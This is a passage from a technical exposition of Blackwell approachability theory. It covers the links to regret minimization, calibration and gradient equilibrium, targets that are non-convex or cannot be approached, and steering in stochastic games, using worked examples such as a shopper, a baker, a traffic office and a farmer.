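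The halfspace oracle is easy to compute here. Given nonnegative weights on A and B, the shopper splits the order in proportion to them, and the weighted sum of the two payoffs is then zero at any prices. Blackwell's strategy therefore divides each order in proportion to the accumulated regrets, counting negative regrets as zero. With the prices in the table, the shopper orders shares of 1/2, 0, 3/4 and 1/2 from A and pays EUR 9.25 instead of EUR 9.50.

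For a general decision set K, Abernethy and colleagues use the payoff vector (⟨c, w⟩, −c). Its inner product with (1, w′) is ⟨c, w⟩ − ⟨c, w′⟩, the amount the learner would have saved by choosing w′ instead of w. The target contains the payoff vectors for which this amount is zero or less for every w′ in K. If an approachability algorithm brings the average payoff within distance D of this target, the average regret is at most (1 + ‖K‖)·D, where ‖K‖ is the length of the longest vector in K.

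Calibrated forecasting can also be treated as an approachability problem. If a forecaster is calibrated, then it rains, for example, on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Abernethy and colleagues let the forecaster choose from a grid of probabilities with spacing ε and record the forecast errors separately for each grid value. The target is a small region around zero. A forecaster who knew the day's chance of rain could announce the nearest grid value, so the target is approachable even if an adversary picks the weather. They convert the problem to online linear optimization and obtain an algorithm whose computing time per forecast grows like log(1/ε), whereas all earlier methods needed time polynomial in 1/ε.

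### Targets that are not cones

Most targets are not cones. For example, a temperature range of 19 to 21 degrees contains 20 but not its multiple 40. Abernethy and colleagues handle such sets by adding a coordinate that always equals 1. The range becomes the line segment from (1, 19) to (1, 21), and all nonnegative multiples of its points form a wedge-shaped cone. The average payoff z becomes (1, z), and the player steers it toward this cone.

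Distances shrink in this lifted space. An average of 25 degrees is 4 degrees from the range, but (1, 25) is only 0.19 from the wedge. For a target set S whose longest vector has length ‖S‖, Abernethy and colleagues show that

dist(z, S) ≤ (1 + ‖S‖) · dist((1, z), wedge).

The distance to S is therefore at most (1 + ‖S‖)·Regret/T, which for the temperature range is 22 times the bound for a cone. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* reduces the factor to 2 with a lifting that uses ‖S‖ as the constant coordinate. With a constant of 21, the average of 25 degrees lies 2.83 from the new wedge.

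The same paper also shows how to avoid the lifting. Its method relies on a distance formula that works for every closed convex set:

dist(z, S) = max of ⟨u, z⟩ − σ(u) over all u with length at most 1.

As before, the support function σ(u) is the largest value of ⟨u, s⟩ over points s in S. For 25 degrees, the direction u = 1 gives 25 − 21 = 4 and u = −1 gives −25 + 19 = −6, so the distance is 4. The learner now chooses uₜ from the whole unit ball and incurs the loss σ(uₜ) − ⟨uₜ, fₜ⟩. This loss is convex in uₜ but no longer linear, so the learner needs an algorithm for online convex optimization, such as gradient descent. The halfspace oracle keeps the loss at zero or above in every round, and the distance is again at most Regret/T, whatever the opponent does.

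Gradient descent then updates the direction by the rule

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + η·(fₜ − yₜ), shortened to length 1 if necessary,

where η is the step size and yₜ is a point of S that lies farthest in the direction uₜ. The player no longer has to project the average onto S and only has to maximize a linear function over S.

Blackwell's own strategy is a special case of this method. The nearest-point direction is the one that maximizes ⟨u, z⟩ − σ(u) at the current average, so choosing it means following the leader. But follow the leader can have large regret, as the shopper found, and Blackwell's strategy nevertheless works. Rearranging the definition of regret explains why:

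T · distance = Regret − Σ (σ(uₜ) − ⟨uₜ, fₜ⟩).

Each term in the sum measures how far inside the halfspace the payoff landed. In an example from the same paper, the target is the number 0 and the payoffs are −1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. The leader flips direction every round, and its regret grows steadily. But each payoff after the first lands two units inside the halfspace, so the sum grows equally fast, and the average payoff is only 1/T from the target.

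The regret bound alone is not enough to prove that Blackwell's strategy converges. To prove convergence through online learning, the paper adds a penalty on the length of the steering vector u. The penalty shortens u without changing its direction, so the player's actions stay the same, but the regret now grows only like √T.

The paper also gives a faster rate for bounded targets with smooth boundaries, where the steering direction turns only slightly from one round to the next. The distance under Blackwell's strategy is then at most a constant times (1 + ln T)/T. The constant grows with the curvature of the boundary, so the result excludes targets with sharp corners, such as boxes. If the payoffs lie within a region of diameter 1, no payoff is more than 1 away from any target point, and the boundary curves no more sharply than a circle of radius 0.1, the bound is 10·(1 + ln T)/T. This is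 about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, the same as the general bound of 1/√T, and about seven times smaller than the general bound after a million rounds. If the player draws actions at random, the noise in the actual average still shrinks only like 1/√T.

### What happens to the speed of convergence

The conversions turn a good algorithm for either problem into a good algorithm for the other. However, *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best possible rates for the two problems can differ.

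Their counterexample amounts to a shopper who can order from several stalls or stay at home. The payoff has one coordinate per stall, recording what the shopper would have saved by moving that week's purchases there. Staying at home gives zero in every coordinate, so a shopper who never orders is in the target from the first week. The standard conversion turns this trivial problem into a hard one, because the learner must choose weights on the stalls and prepare even for cost vectors that arise only when the shopper buys something. With d stalls, no learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(T log d) over T weeks. The best regret bound therefore gives an error of order 1/√T, even though the shopper can achieve zero error by staying at home. Dann and colleagues also modify the example so that no single action is perfect, and the gap between the two convergence speeds can still be arbitrarily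 large.

The choice of distance also affects the speed of convergence. When a learner chooses among K options over T rounds, approachability with Euclidean distance can lead to regret of order √(TK), while the optimal regret is of order √(T log K). With 1,000 options, √(TK) is about 12 times √(T log K). Dann and colleagues note that measuring distance by the largest coordinate gives the optimal regret in many problems.

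Dann and colleagues also found a conversion that does preserve speed, but it leads to a less familiar kind of regret. Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed decision. A more general version, φ-regret, compares the learner with a rule φ applied to all its past decisions, such as "move every order from A to B". Usually the rule must always produce an allowed decision. Dann and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that each rule leave at least one allowed decision unchanged. Every approachability problem then has an equivalent φ-regret problem with exactly the same accumulated error. They prove that some of these problems cannot be turned into φ-regret problems of the usual kind by any linear transformation. This suggests that some approachability problems cannot be expressed as standard regret problems without losing speed.

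### Actions that are hard to optimize

Every algorithm so far relies on a halfspace oracle, which can be infeasible to compute if an action is, say, a delivery route through hundreds of towns. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber and Massalha, 2025) studies a player who can only optimize approximately. For any nonnegative costs, the player's subroutine returns an action whose cost is at most α times the minimum, where α ≥ 1.

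Such a player may fail to approach a target that is approachable in principle, and scaling the target by the factor α may not help. In one of their examples, the player picks a number x between 1 and α, the payoff is (x, 1), and the target is the point (1, 1). With α = 2, the subroutine may return x = 2 every time, so the payoff is always (2, 1), which is neither the original target nor the doubled target (2, 2).

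Garber and Massalha solve this problem for players who always accept a smaller loss. They enlarge the target by α and add every vector that is at least as small in all coordinates as some point of the enlarged set. In the example, (2, 1) now counts as a success because it is no worse than (2, 2). If the original target is approachable and all actions and losses are nonnegative, their algorithm approaches the new target at the optimal rate of 1/√T. It makes on the order of T² calls to the subroutine, or about a million for 1,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. If the opponent's actions are also hard to optimize over, the target grows further and the number of calls rises to the order of T³.

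This solution doesn't carry over to most aspiration sets, because their metrics are not losses. In the fruit errand with α = 2, the enlarged target is twenty pieces for at most EUR 20, and adding all smaller vectors would include the empty basket. A guarantee of reaching this set would be useless to someone who wants fruit, because buying nothing would satisfy it.

### Gradient equilibrium

Suppose a baker wants to sell out on 10 percent of days. The baker can raise the daily stock by nine loaves after selling out and lower it by one loaf otherwise. If demand has an upper limit, the stock cannot keep rising or falling forever, so increases and decreases must balance in the long run, which happens exactly when the baker sells out on one day in ten.

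The rule is an instance of online gradient descent. The baker's loss function has slope −0.9 on days when the bread sells out and +0.1 on other days, and each change in stock is −10 times the slope. A sequence of decisions achieves gradient equilibrium if the average of these slopes, or gradients when the decision is a vector, goes to zero. Neither gradient equilibrium nor low regret implies the other.

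*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) nevertheless shows that algorithms for the two goals are equally powerful. Gradient equilibrium becomes an approachability problem when the payoff is the negative gradient and the target is the zero vector. The paper assumes that gradients have length at most L and are restorative beyond some radius h, meaning that a step against the gradient never points outward there. In the baker's case, h is the largest possible demand. Under these conditions, the target is approachable, and an approachability algorithm that tolerates a few oracle errors achieves gradient equilibrium at the same rate, up to a constant factor.

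The oracle errors arise because the player doesn't know h. In the paper's solution, the player makes decisions of growing size, so that they eventually exceed h. If the size in round t is t, the oracle can fail about h times, and if the size is 2 to the power t, only about log₂ h times. With a maximum demand of 100 loaves, this means about 7 failures instead of 100. Such decisions would be impractical for an actual baker, who under the second schedule would have to bake either about a million loaves or none on day 20. The share of sold-out days would still converge to 10 percent, because gradient equilibrium, like approachability, restricts only the average.

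The opposite conversion requires the target to be a cone that satisfies Blackwell's halfspace condition and payoffs to have length at most L. Given an algorithm for gradient equilibrium, the paper constructs an approachability algorithm that keeps the average payoff's distance from the target no larger than the error the original algorithm guarantees for gradients of length 3L and h = 0. Lifting extends this result to other closed convex targets. The proof constructs a point of the target that lies close to the average payoff, whereas Abernethy and colleagues show that no direction separates the average payoff from the target by much.

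These conversions also transfer useful properties between the two problems. Gradient descent with a constant step size, the standard method for gradient equilibrium, yields a regret-minimizing algorithm that requires no tuning and can be run without knowing L or the number of rounds in advance. Conversely, some regret-minimizing algorithms yield gradient equilibrium methods with smaller errors when the gradients are predictable, and others yield methods whose guarantees hold over every time interval, not only the whole run.

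### Several targets at once

A player may also face several targets, each with its own payoff. Suppose a landlord must run a noisy machine for one hour a day and can divide the hour between two flats. Each tenant's target is an average of zero hours of noise. The landlord can meet either target by always running the machine in the other flat, but cannot meet both, because the two averages always add up to one hour. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) use an equivalent example in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* to show that a player may be able to approach two targets separately but not together.

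A stronger oracle replaces the halfspace oracle. It takes one steering direction for each of m targets, and weights that sum to 1. It must return a single action that satisfies the weighted average of the halfspace conditions, up to an error ε, whatever the opponent does. In the noise example, no such oracle exists for small ε, because with equal weights every division of the hour gives an average of half an hour.

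The algorithm of Hu and colleagues runs a separate no-regret learner for each target and shifts weight toward targets whose conditions the payoffs have been violating. They describe each target as the set of payoffs that keep ⟨u, v⟩ at or below a threshold for every u in some collection of directions. If Rᵢ(T) bounds the regret of learner i, and L bounds the size of ⟨u, v⟩ in any round, then the average payoff for target i exceeds the threshold in any of these directions by at most

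ε + (Rᵢ(T) + L·√(2T·ln m)) / T.

This holds for all m targets at once. The last term grows only with the square root of the logarithm of m. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, it contributes 0.012 for two targets and 0.030 for a hundred. Having many targets therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, provided the oracle exists. Hu and colleagues use the method to build predictors that must pass two kinds of statistical test at once, one of which is calibration.

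### Choosing an algorithm

A designer who knows that a target is approachable can choose among several ways to steer toward it. In the table, D is the largest possible distance between a payoff and a point of the target. The bounds apply to the average of expected payoffs and hold against every opponent.

| Method | What the player computes from the target | Bound on the distance after T rounds |
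|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's projection | Nearest point to the average | D/√T |
| Gradient descent, T known in advance | Farthest point in a given direction | 3D/√T |
| Gradient descent, T unknown | Farthest point in a given direction | 5.7·D/√T |
| Replies to an imagined opponent | A reply that puts the payoff in the target | D/√T |

The projection method has the best constant of the first three. Gradient descent with T unknown needs 32 times as many rounds for the same guarantee, but each round may take much less computation if the projection is hard to compute.

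The reply method, which Bernstein and Shimkin introduced in 2015, avoids both computations. In each round, the player solves the scalar game for the current steering direction, which gives a safe action for the player and a worst-case strategy for the opponent. The player takes the safe action and finds a reply to the worst-case strategy that would have put the payoff in the target. The next steering direction is the sum of all actual payoffs minus the sum of these imagined payoffs. By the minimax theorem, each new difference between the two payoffs makes an angle of at least 90° with the current steering direction, so the accumulated error grows only like √T, as in Blackwell's proof. The imagined payoffs all lie in the target, so their average does too, and the average of the actual payoffs approaches the target.

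*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The learner makes d-dimensional decisions and wants low regret against every affine rule that turns allowed decisions into allowed decisions. The standard approach runs an ordinary no-regret learner over the set of all such rules, which is computationally intractable for general convex decision sets. The only earlier efficient algorithm had a regret bound of order d⁴√T. The paper uses the reply method to reduce this to d√T, a thousandfold improvement for d = 10 if constants are ignored, and proves that no algorithm can do better in general when T is large. The learner must reshape the decision set before the first round, however, and this step may itself take a lot of computation.

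## Targets that cannot be approached and targets that are not convex

In matching pennies, a player might aim to win at least 20 cents a round on average. An opponent who tosses the coin each time, without watching what the player does, holds the player's expected win to zero, so the long-run average falls 20 cents short.

A set is excludable if the opponent has a strategy that keeps the average payoff at least some fixed distance away from it in the long run. If a closed convex set fails Blackwell's condition, the opponent can exclude it by repeating a mixed action against which no reply gives an expected payoff in the set. Every closed convex set is therefore either approachable or excludable.

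The same thing happens with two criteria. Each morning, a traffic office decides whether cars should spread over North Street and South Street or all avoid whichever street has roadworks. At the same time, a utility company decides which street to dig up. The table shows the delays in minutes on North Street and South Street, in that order.

| | Roadworks in North Street | Roadworks in South Street |
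|---|---|---|
| Cars spread out | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Cars avoid the roadworks | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |

Suppose the office wants an average delay of at most 3 minutes on each street. If the company always digs up North Street, the delay on South Street is 4 or 5 minutes every day, so the target is excludable.

*Approachability in repeated games* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2009) gives a short certificate that a set with flat sides is excludable. The certificate is a direction u, which sets the weights on the metrics, and a mixed action q of the opponent. Whatever action the player takes against q, the weighted sum is above σ(u), the largest weighted sum in the target. In the traffic example, u puts all the weight on South Street and q is "always dig up North Street". The weighted sum is then at least 4, but no point in the target has a weighted sum above 3.

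### How far to enlarge the target

A player who cannot reach a target can still try to get close. The δ-enlargement of a set S contains every point within distance δ of S. According to Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, the smallest approachable enlargement of a closed convex set has

δ = max over q of (min over p of the distance from f(p, q) to S).

This is the distance by which the best reply to the worst mixture misses S. The distance formula from the previous section and the minimax theorem turn it into a search over directions:

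δ = max of v(u) − σ(u) over all u with length at most 1.

Here v(u) is the lowest weighted sum the player can guarantee, which is the value of a scalar game. For the traffic office, a few directions give the following results.

| Weights on North and South | Lowest sum the office can guarantee | Largest sum in the target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 3.54 | 4.24 | −0.71 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 4.00 | 4.20 | −0.20 |
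| (0.28, 0.96) | 4.68 | 3.72 | 0.96 |
| (0, 1) | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The worst direction puts all the weight on one street, so δ is 1 minute. The enlarged target contains (3, 4) and (4, 3) but not (4, 4), which lies 1.41 minutes from the original target. An office that spreads the cars every day stays inside the enlarged target.

With many criteria, this search becomes impractical. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether a set is approachable is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. This holds even when the target is a single point or only sets a minimum for each criterion. The certificate requires finding a direction and a mixture together, and the test multiplies these two unknowns. If either were known, a linear program could find the other.

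Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give an approximate method, which checks a grid of directions and narrows down the smallest sufficient margin. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game for a fixed number of criteria, but the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A grid that needs about 100 directions for two criteria would need about 10 billion for ten. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) extends the hardness result to the related question of whether a learner can hold several possible types of opponent to prescribed payoffs at once.

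The player doesn't need to know δ. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences*, shows that Blackwell's strategy, aimed at the original set, approaches the smallest approachable enlargement of that set. The nearest point of the enlarged set lies on the line from the average to the nearest point of the original set, so aiming at either set steers the average in the same direction. The average's distance from the original set exceeds δ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T.

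This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the strategy solves a scalar game for only one direction per round. It may find a direction in which the player cannot enforce the halfspace, which would prove that the target is excludable. But an opponent who isn't fully adversarial may never push the average in that direction. Mannor and colleagues point out that a player can therefore approach the smallest enlargement without learning whether the original target was approachable.

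### The best target in hindsight

The margin δ allows for the worst mixture, which the opponent may never play. If the utility company digs up each street half the time, the office can hold both average delays to 2.5 minutes by telling cars to avoid the roadworks. A regret-minimizing learner adapts when the opponent's play is less harmful than the worst case, because its benchmark is the best fixed decision for the costs that actually occurred. Mannor and colleagues ask whether a player can also approach the smallest enlargement of the target that some fixed mixed action would have reached against the opponent's actual play.

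This is impossible in general, and the traffic table uses the payoffs from one of their counterexamples. Suppose the office wants both averages to meet the lowest common limit that a fixed policy could have met in hindsight, and the company first digs up North Street for a long time. That limit is then 4 minutes, and the office can meet it only by spreading the cars on nearly all days, which brings the averages close to (3, 4).

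The company then digs up South Street for the same length of time. Over both periods, avoiding the roadworks would have given (2.5, 2.5), so the limit in hindsight drops to 2.5. But North Street had a delay of about 3 minutes in the first period and has at least 4 in the second, so its average is at least about 3.5, a minute above the limit. The company can repeat this forever with longer and longer periods.

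Ordinary regret doesn't have this problem, because the loss of the best fixed decision over two combined periods is never lower than the average of the best losses in each period. In the traffic example, by contrast, the best limit is 4 in each period but only 2.5 overall, because the long delays fall on different streets and even out.

Mannor and colleagues prove that the player can achieve a family of weaker goals. The player chooses a response function, which assigns a mixed action to every average behavior of the opponent. The margin is the largest distance from the target that can result from dividing the opponent's play into periods, responding to each period separately, and averaging the payoffs. With best responses and evenly divided roadworks, this goal allows 3.5 minutes per street, while an older relaxation allows 4.

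Mannor and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to know the payoff table. It plays in blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more rounds, starting a new no-regret learner in each block and keeping the steering direction fixed within it. Its error after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/4), so cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times at the usual, faster rate. They leave open whether a player can achieve more ambitious goals than these.

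### Either this or that

Two people sit in a boat, and on every stroke each pulls toward the north bank or the south bank. If both pull north, the boat moves 2 meters north. If both pull south, it moves 2 meters south, and if they pull in opposite directions, it stays still. One of them, the player, wants the boat's average drift to be at least 1 meter per stroke toward either bank.

The target consists of all numbers at or below −1 and all numbers at or above 1, so it isn't convex. For every mixed action of the opponent, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoff in the target. If the opponent pulls north at least half the time, the player can always pull north, and otherwise always south. But an opponent who pulls south whenever the boat has drifted north, and north whenever it has drifted south, keeps the average near zero, outside the target. *Opportunistic Approachability and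 Generalized No-Regret Problems* (Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin, 2014) uses this game to show that having a reply to every mixed action is not sufficient for approachability when the target isn't convex.

A player can always approach the convex hull of such a target, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) notes that the replies that put the payoff in the target also put it in the hull, which is enough to make a convex set approachable. In the boat example, the hull is the entire number line, so it includes the average drift of zero that the player wanted to avoid.

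Blackwell also gave a sufficient condition that doesn't require convexity. From every point outside the set, the player must be able to enforce the halfspace whose boundary passes through a nearest point of the set, as in the steering strategy. A closed set with this property is called a B-set, and the steering strategy approaches it at the usual rate of 1/√T. The boat's target is not a B-set, because the nearest points to an average of 0 are −1 and 1, and no action guarantees a drift of 1 meter in either direction.

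Spinat completed the characterization in *A necessary and sufficient condition for approachability* (2002), proving that a closed set is approachable if and only if it contains a B-set. Hou had found such a condition independently. An either-or goal is approachable whenever one of its options is approachable alone, because the player can ignore the other. *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* (2011) also mentions a non-convex example by Spinat that is approachable although no smaller part of it is. The theorem gives little help with finding a strategy, because the proof that Perchet sketches shows that the inner B-set exists without constructing it.

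Without convexity, a set may also be neither approachable nor excludable. Suppose an inspector can open or skip each crate that arrives, and the supplier decides which crates are defective. The inspector wants to end up in one of two situations:

- They have opened half the crates and found defects in at most a quarter of all crates.
- They have opened every crate and found defects in at least a quarter.

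If the inspector knows that exactly 100 crates will come, they can open the first 50. If at most 25 of those are defective, they skip the rest. Otherwise, they open the rest too. Either way, they meet the goal at crate 100.

If the inspection has no fixed end, the supplier can send defective crates while the inspector is opening about half and good crates while the inspector is opening nearly all. The inspector then has to keep moving between the two, and the average keeps leaving the target. But the supplier cannot exclude the target, because the inspector can reach it at any crate number chosen in advance.

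A target is weakly approachable if, for every sufficiently long game of known length, the player has a strategy that brings the final average close to it. Vieille proved in *Weak Approachability* (1992) that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable. A set can be neither approachable nor excludable when the length is unknown, but knowing the length rules this out, though the player may need a different strategy for each length.

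### Opponents who are not adversarial

In the boat example, the player fails only because the opponent keeps changing direction. If the opponent pulls north 70 percent of the time regardless of what happens, the player can pull north too and average a drift of 1.4 meters. Bernstein and colleagues call a strategy opportunistic if it exploits such a pattern without knowing it in advance.

The strategy forecasts the opponent's next action with calibrated probabilities, then plays a reply whose payoff would be in the target if the forecast were correct. The average payoff approaches the convex hull of the target against any opponent. If the opponent plays the same mixed action every round, the average approaches the target itself, except possibly at mixed actions where the chosen reply changes abruptly.

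Other guarantees fall between these extremes. If the opponent's probability of pulling north varies but stays between 60 and 80 percent, the average drift ends up between 1.2 and 1.6 meters. If the range includes 50 percent, where the player's reply switches from south to north, the guaranteed range of drift can again include zero. Calibration also requires a lot of computation, and Bernstein and colleagues note that efficient algorithms are known only for opponents with two actions.

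Principato and Stoltz apply this approach to their interval-forecasting problem, in which no strategy can guarantee a useful interval length against an unrestricted opponent. Their strategy keeps the miss rate at the required level on any data, but the average length depends on how adversarial the data are. For exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, the strategy recovers the length guarantee appropriate to that case. It also gives guarantees for intermediate cases such as time series.

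### Writing an either-or goal

A user may want an aspiration planner to buy either ten oranges or ten apples, but no mixture. The convex hull of these two baskets contains every mixture of ten pieces, including five of each. A planner given the hull as its aspiration set may therefore buy one of the mixtures the user meant to rule out.

Giving the planner the original non-convex set wouldn't solve this, because the planner works with expected Totals. If it tosses a coin to choose between ten oranges and ten apples, the expected Total is five of each, which lies outside the set even though both possible baskets are acceptable. A plan that always buys five of each has the same expected Total, so the planner can't use expected Totals to tell the two plans apart.

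The user can choose one fruit beforehand, which gives a convex goal, but then the agent cannot switch if that fruit sells out. Or the user can add a metric that equals 1 if the final basket is mixed and 0 otherwise, and require its expected value to be 0. The aspiration set is then convex, and since the new metric is never negative, a mixed basket must have probability zero. If the agent cannot rule out a mixed basket, the user can allow a probability of up to 5 percent.

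This works because the user's condition concerns the basket at the end of each episode. In the boat example, the condition concerns the long-run average, so no record of individual strokes can replace it. Choosing a bank beforehand doesn't help either, because the opponent can rule out either bank by always pulling toward the other.

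## Steering in environments with states

In the games so far, every round starts from the same situation, regardless of earlier actions. In many tasks, though, an action changes what the player can do later. Suppose a farmer decides each season whether to plant a field or rest it. Planting a fertile field yields 3 tonnes and exhausts it. Planting an exhausted field yields 1 tonne and leaves it exhausted unless a flood restores it, which happens in one season out of ten. Resting yields nothing but makes the field fertile. Planting uses one unit of water, and resting uses none.

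Each season's payoff vector consists of harvest and water. Planting yields more than resting in any single season, but a farmer who plants every season harvests less in the long run than one who rests the field whenever it is exhausted.

| Policy | Expected seasons from one fertile field to the next | Expected harvest in that time (tonnes) | Average harvest per season | Average water per season |
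|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plant | 11 | 13 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Plant if fertile, rest if exhausted | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| Always rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A farmer who always plants harvests 3 tonnes from the fertile field and then 1 tonne in each of ten exhausted seasons on average. That is 13 tonnes in 11 seasons, or about 1.18 tonnes per season.

In Blackwell's game, the player turns a steering direction into an action by solving a one-round scalar game. The farmer's scalar problem extends over many seasons, so its solution is a policy. The best policy is to plant when the field is fertile and rest it when it is exhausted if all the weight is on harvest, and never to plant if all the weight is on water.

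### Returning to a reference state

Shimkin and Shwartz extended Blackwell's theorem to environments with states in 1993, and Mannor and Shimkin built their learning algorithms on this extension. The setting is a stochastic game with finitely many states. In each step, both players see the current state and choose actions at the same time. These actions determine the payoff vector and the probabilities of the next state. The farmer's opponent might be an upstream neighbor with a dam, who can affect both the harvest and the chance of a flood.

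The theory assumes that play keeps returning to some reference state, whatever policies the two players follow. The expected square of the return time must also stay below a fixed bound, which keeps very long absences rare. The fertile field can serve as the reference state as long as the neighbor cannot stop the floods completely. Otherwise, a farmer who always planted might never see a fertile field again. Mannor and Shimkin mention that a weaker assumption also works, though the theorem becomes more complicated. Under it, a player needs only some policy that guarantees the return, such as the farmer's policy of resting the field.

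The player faces the same situation at every return to the reference state, so the stretches between returns can serve as rounds. At each visit, the player computes the steering direction as in Blackwell's strategy, using the average payoff per step so far, and follows the best policy for the resulting scalar game until the next return.

Suppose the farmer wants an average harvest of at least 1.2 tonnes with at most 0.45 units of water. After one season of planting and one of rest, the averages are 1.5 tonnes and 0.5 units. Only water is over its limit, so the farmer rests the field for another season, which brings the averages to 1 tonne and 0.33 units. Now only the harvest falls short, so the farmer plants and then rests again. After five seasons, the averages are 1.2 tonnes and 0.4 units, which meet both limits.

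Both forms of Blackwell's condition also apply in environments with states. Let v(u) now be the lowest long-run average of the weighted sum that the player can guarantee in direction u. A closed convex set is approachable if and only if v(u) ≤ σ(u) for every direction u. Equivalently, the player must have a reply to every stationary policy of the opponent, meaning one that depends only on the current state. The reply may mix several stationary policies. If the player has no such reply to some stationary policy, the opponent can exclude the set by following that policy.

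The farmer's strategy isn't stationary, because it depends on the average so far as well as on the state of the field. Mannor and Shimkin point out that, against an adversary, some targets are approachable with general strategies but not with stationary ones. Without an adversary, a stationary policy is always enough, although it may have to randomize. For example, the farmer could plant a fertile field with probability 3/4 and always rest an exhausted one. The long-run averages would then be 1.29 tonnes and 0.43 units of water, and the farmer wouldn't need to keep records.

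### When a choice is irreversible

Without the assumption about returning, a player can lose the ability to correct an error. Suppose the farmer must turn the field into either an orchard or a pasture in the first year and can never change it afterwards. The orchard yields 2 tonnes of fruit a year, and the pasture yields 2 tonnes of milk. The target is an average of exactly 1 tonne of each a year.

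At the start, this target passes the halfspace test in every direction. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so in any direction one of the two choices has a weighted sum no higher than the target's. But the average payoff will stay at (2, 0) or (0, 2) forever, and both points are 1.41 away from the target. Once the farmer has an orchard, moving in the steering direction requires milk, which no policy can produce.

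If the farmer instead leased the land a year at a time and always got it back bare, an orchard one year and a pasture the next would bring the average to the target. The bare land would then be the reference state.

Mannor and Shimkin trace the difficulty to the value of the scalar game, which can depend on the initial state if play need not return. They suggest requiring the halfspace test to hold from every state. This correctly rules out the farmer's target, since the orchard fails the test in the direction of milk, but it also rules out some targets that the player could approach by staying away from a bad state. A later result by Milman (2006) doesn't assume that play returns, but Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2025), in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, note that computing the resulting policy requires constants that a learner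 doesn't have.

### Learning how to steer

Mannor and Shimkin study a player who knows neither the payoffs nor the transition probabilities. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to steer in one direction by using the weighted sum of the metrics as its reward. But the direction changes as the average moves, so the reward does too. Mannor and Shimkin give two algorithms that handle this differently.

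The many-directions algorithm fixes a grid of directions and runs a separate learner for each. At every return to the reference state, the player switches to the learner for the grid direction closest to the current steering direction and follows it until the next return. The other learners pause, or continue to learn from the same data if their method allows it. Learners used infinitely often eventually steer well, and those used only finitely often don't affect the long-run average. The average payoff therefore approaches the ε-enlargement of the target, where the designer chooses the tolerance ε.

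The size of the grid limits this method. If payoff vectors have length at most M and there are k criteria, the number of directions is of order (4M/ε)^k. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,600 for two criteria and 2.6 million for four, up to a constant factor.

The current-direction algorithm needs only one learner at a time. It keeps the steering direction fixed until the learner has had enough time to come within ε of the best average it can guarantee, then computes a new direction and starts a new learner. This saves memory but discards the information earlier learners gathered, although a designer could pass on an estimate of the transition probabilities. If the tolerance ε shrinks from one phase to the next, the average can approach the target itself instead of an enlargement of it, provided the required learning time grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

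Mannor and Shimkin tested the many-directions algorithm on a simulated greenhouse, with the weather modeled as the controller's opponent. No stationary policy could guarantee the target for temperature and humidity. With a grid of nine directions, the average moved to the target in three runs of 100,000 steps and then stayed mostly along its edge. A simple problem can therefore need far fewer directions than the worst-case number.

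A variant of the algorithm handles targets that the designer cannot fully specify in advance, such as "the highest reward possible within this limit". Each learned direction yields an upper bound on the achievable reward, and the algorithm steers toward the lowest of these bounds. It has to keep training on every direction, because a poor estimate in one of them would give the wrong target.

In the test of this variant, a controller had to keep a message queue short while keeping its average service rate below a limit. With limits of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the estimated rewards correspond to average queues of about 1.0, 1.2 and 2.1 messages. The controller had no opponent, so its task was a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), in which an agent maximizes one expected quantity while keeping others within limits.

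### Episodes that start afresh

If a task consists of separate episodes that all begin in the same state, the player automatically goes back to that state after each episode. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*. Each episode lasts H steps, and an opponent influences both the payoffs and the transitions. The return of an episode is the sum of its payoff vectors. The player wants the average return over K episodes to approach a closed convex target set. A farmer who leases a new field in every episode can meet the target of fruit and milk on average by planting orchards in half the episodes.

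The player knows the payoffs but has to learn the transition probabilities. Each episode involves three computations:

1. *Planning.* The player converts the game into a scalar one by applying the current steering direction to the payoffs. Working backward from the last step, the player then computes an equilibrium of the estimated game and follows its own half of it.
2. *Model update.* The player counts how often each combination of state and actions led to each next state, and updates the estimated probabilities.
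3. *Direction update.* The player adds the new return to the average and computes the next steering direction, either by projecting the average onto the target or by the gradient step that needs only the farthest point of the target.

The player is trying to keep the weighted sum low, so the planning algorithm accounts for uncertainty by subtracting a bonus from the estimated value of each combination of state and actions. The bonus for a combination tried t times is proportional to 1/√t. Rarely tried combinations therefore look attractive, and the player explores them until the estimates improve.

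Let S be the number of states, A and B the numbers of actions of the player and the opponent, and d the number of criteria. Yu and colleagues prove that with high probability the distance between the average return and the target is at most

δ + C · √(min(d, S) · d · H⁴ · S · A · B · ι / K).

Here C is a constant, ι is a logarithmic factor, and δ is the margin of the smallest approachable enlargement, which the player again doesn't need to know. Both ways of updating the direction achieve this bound.

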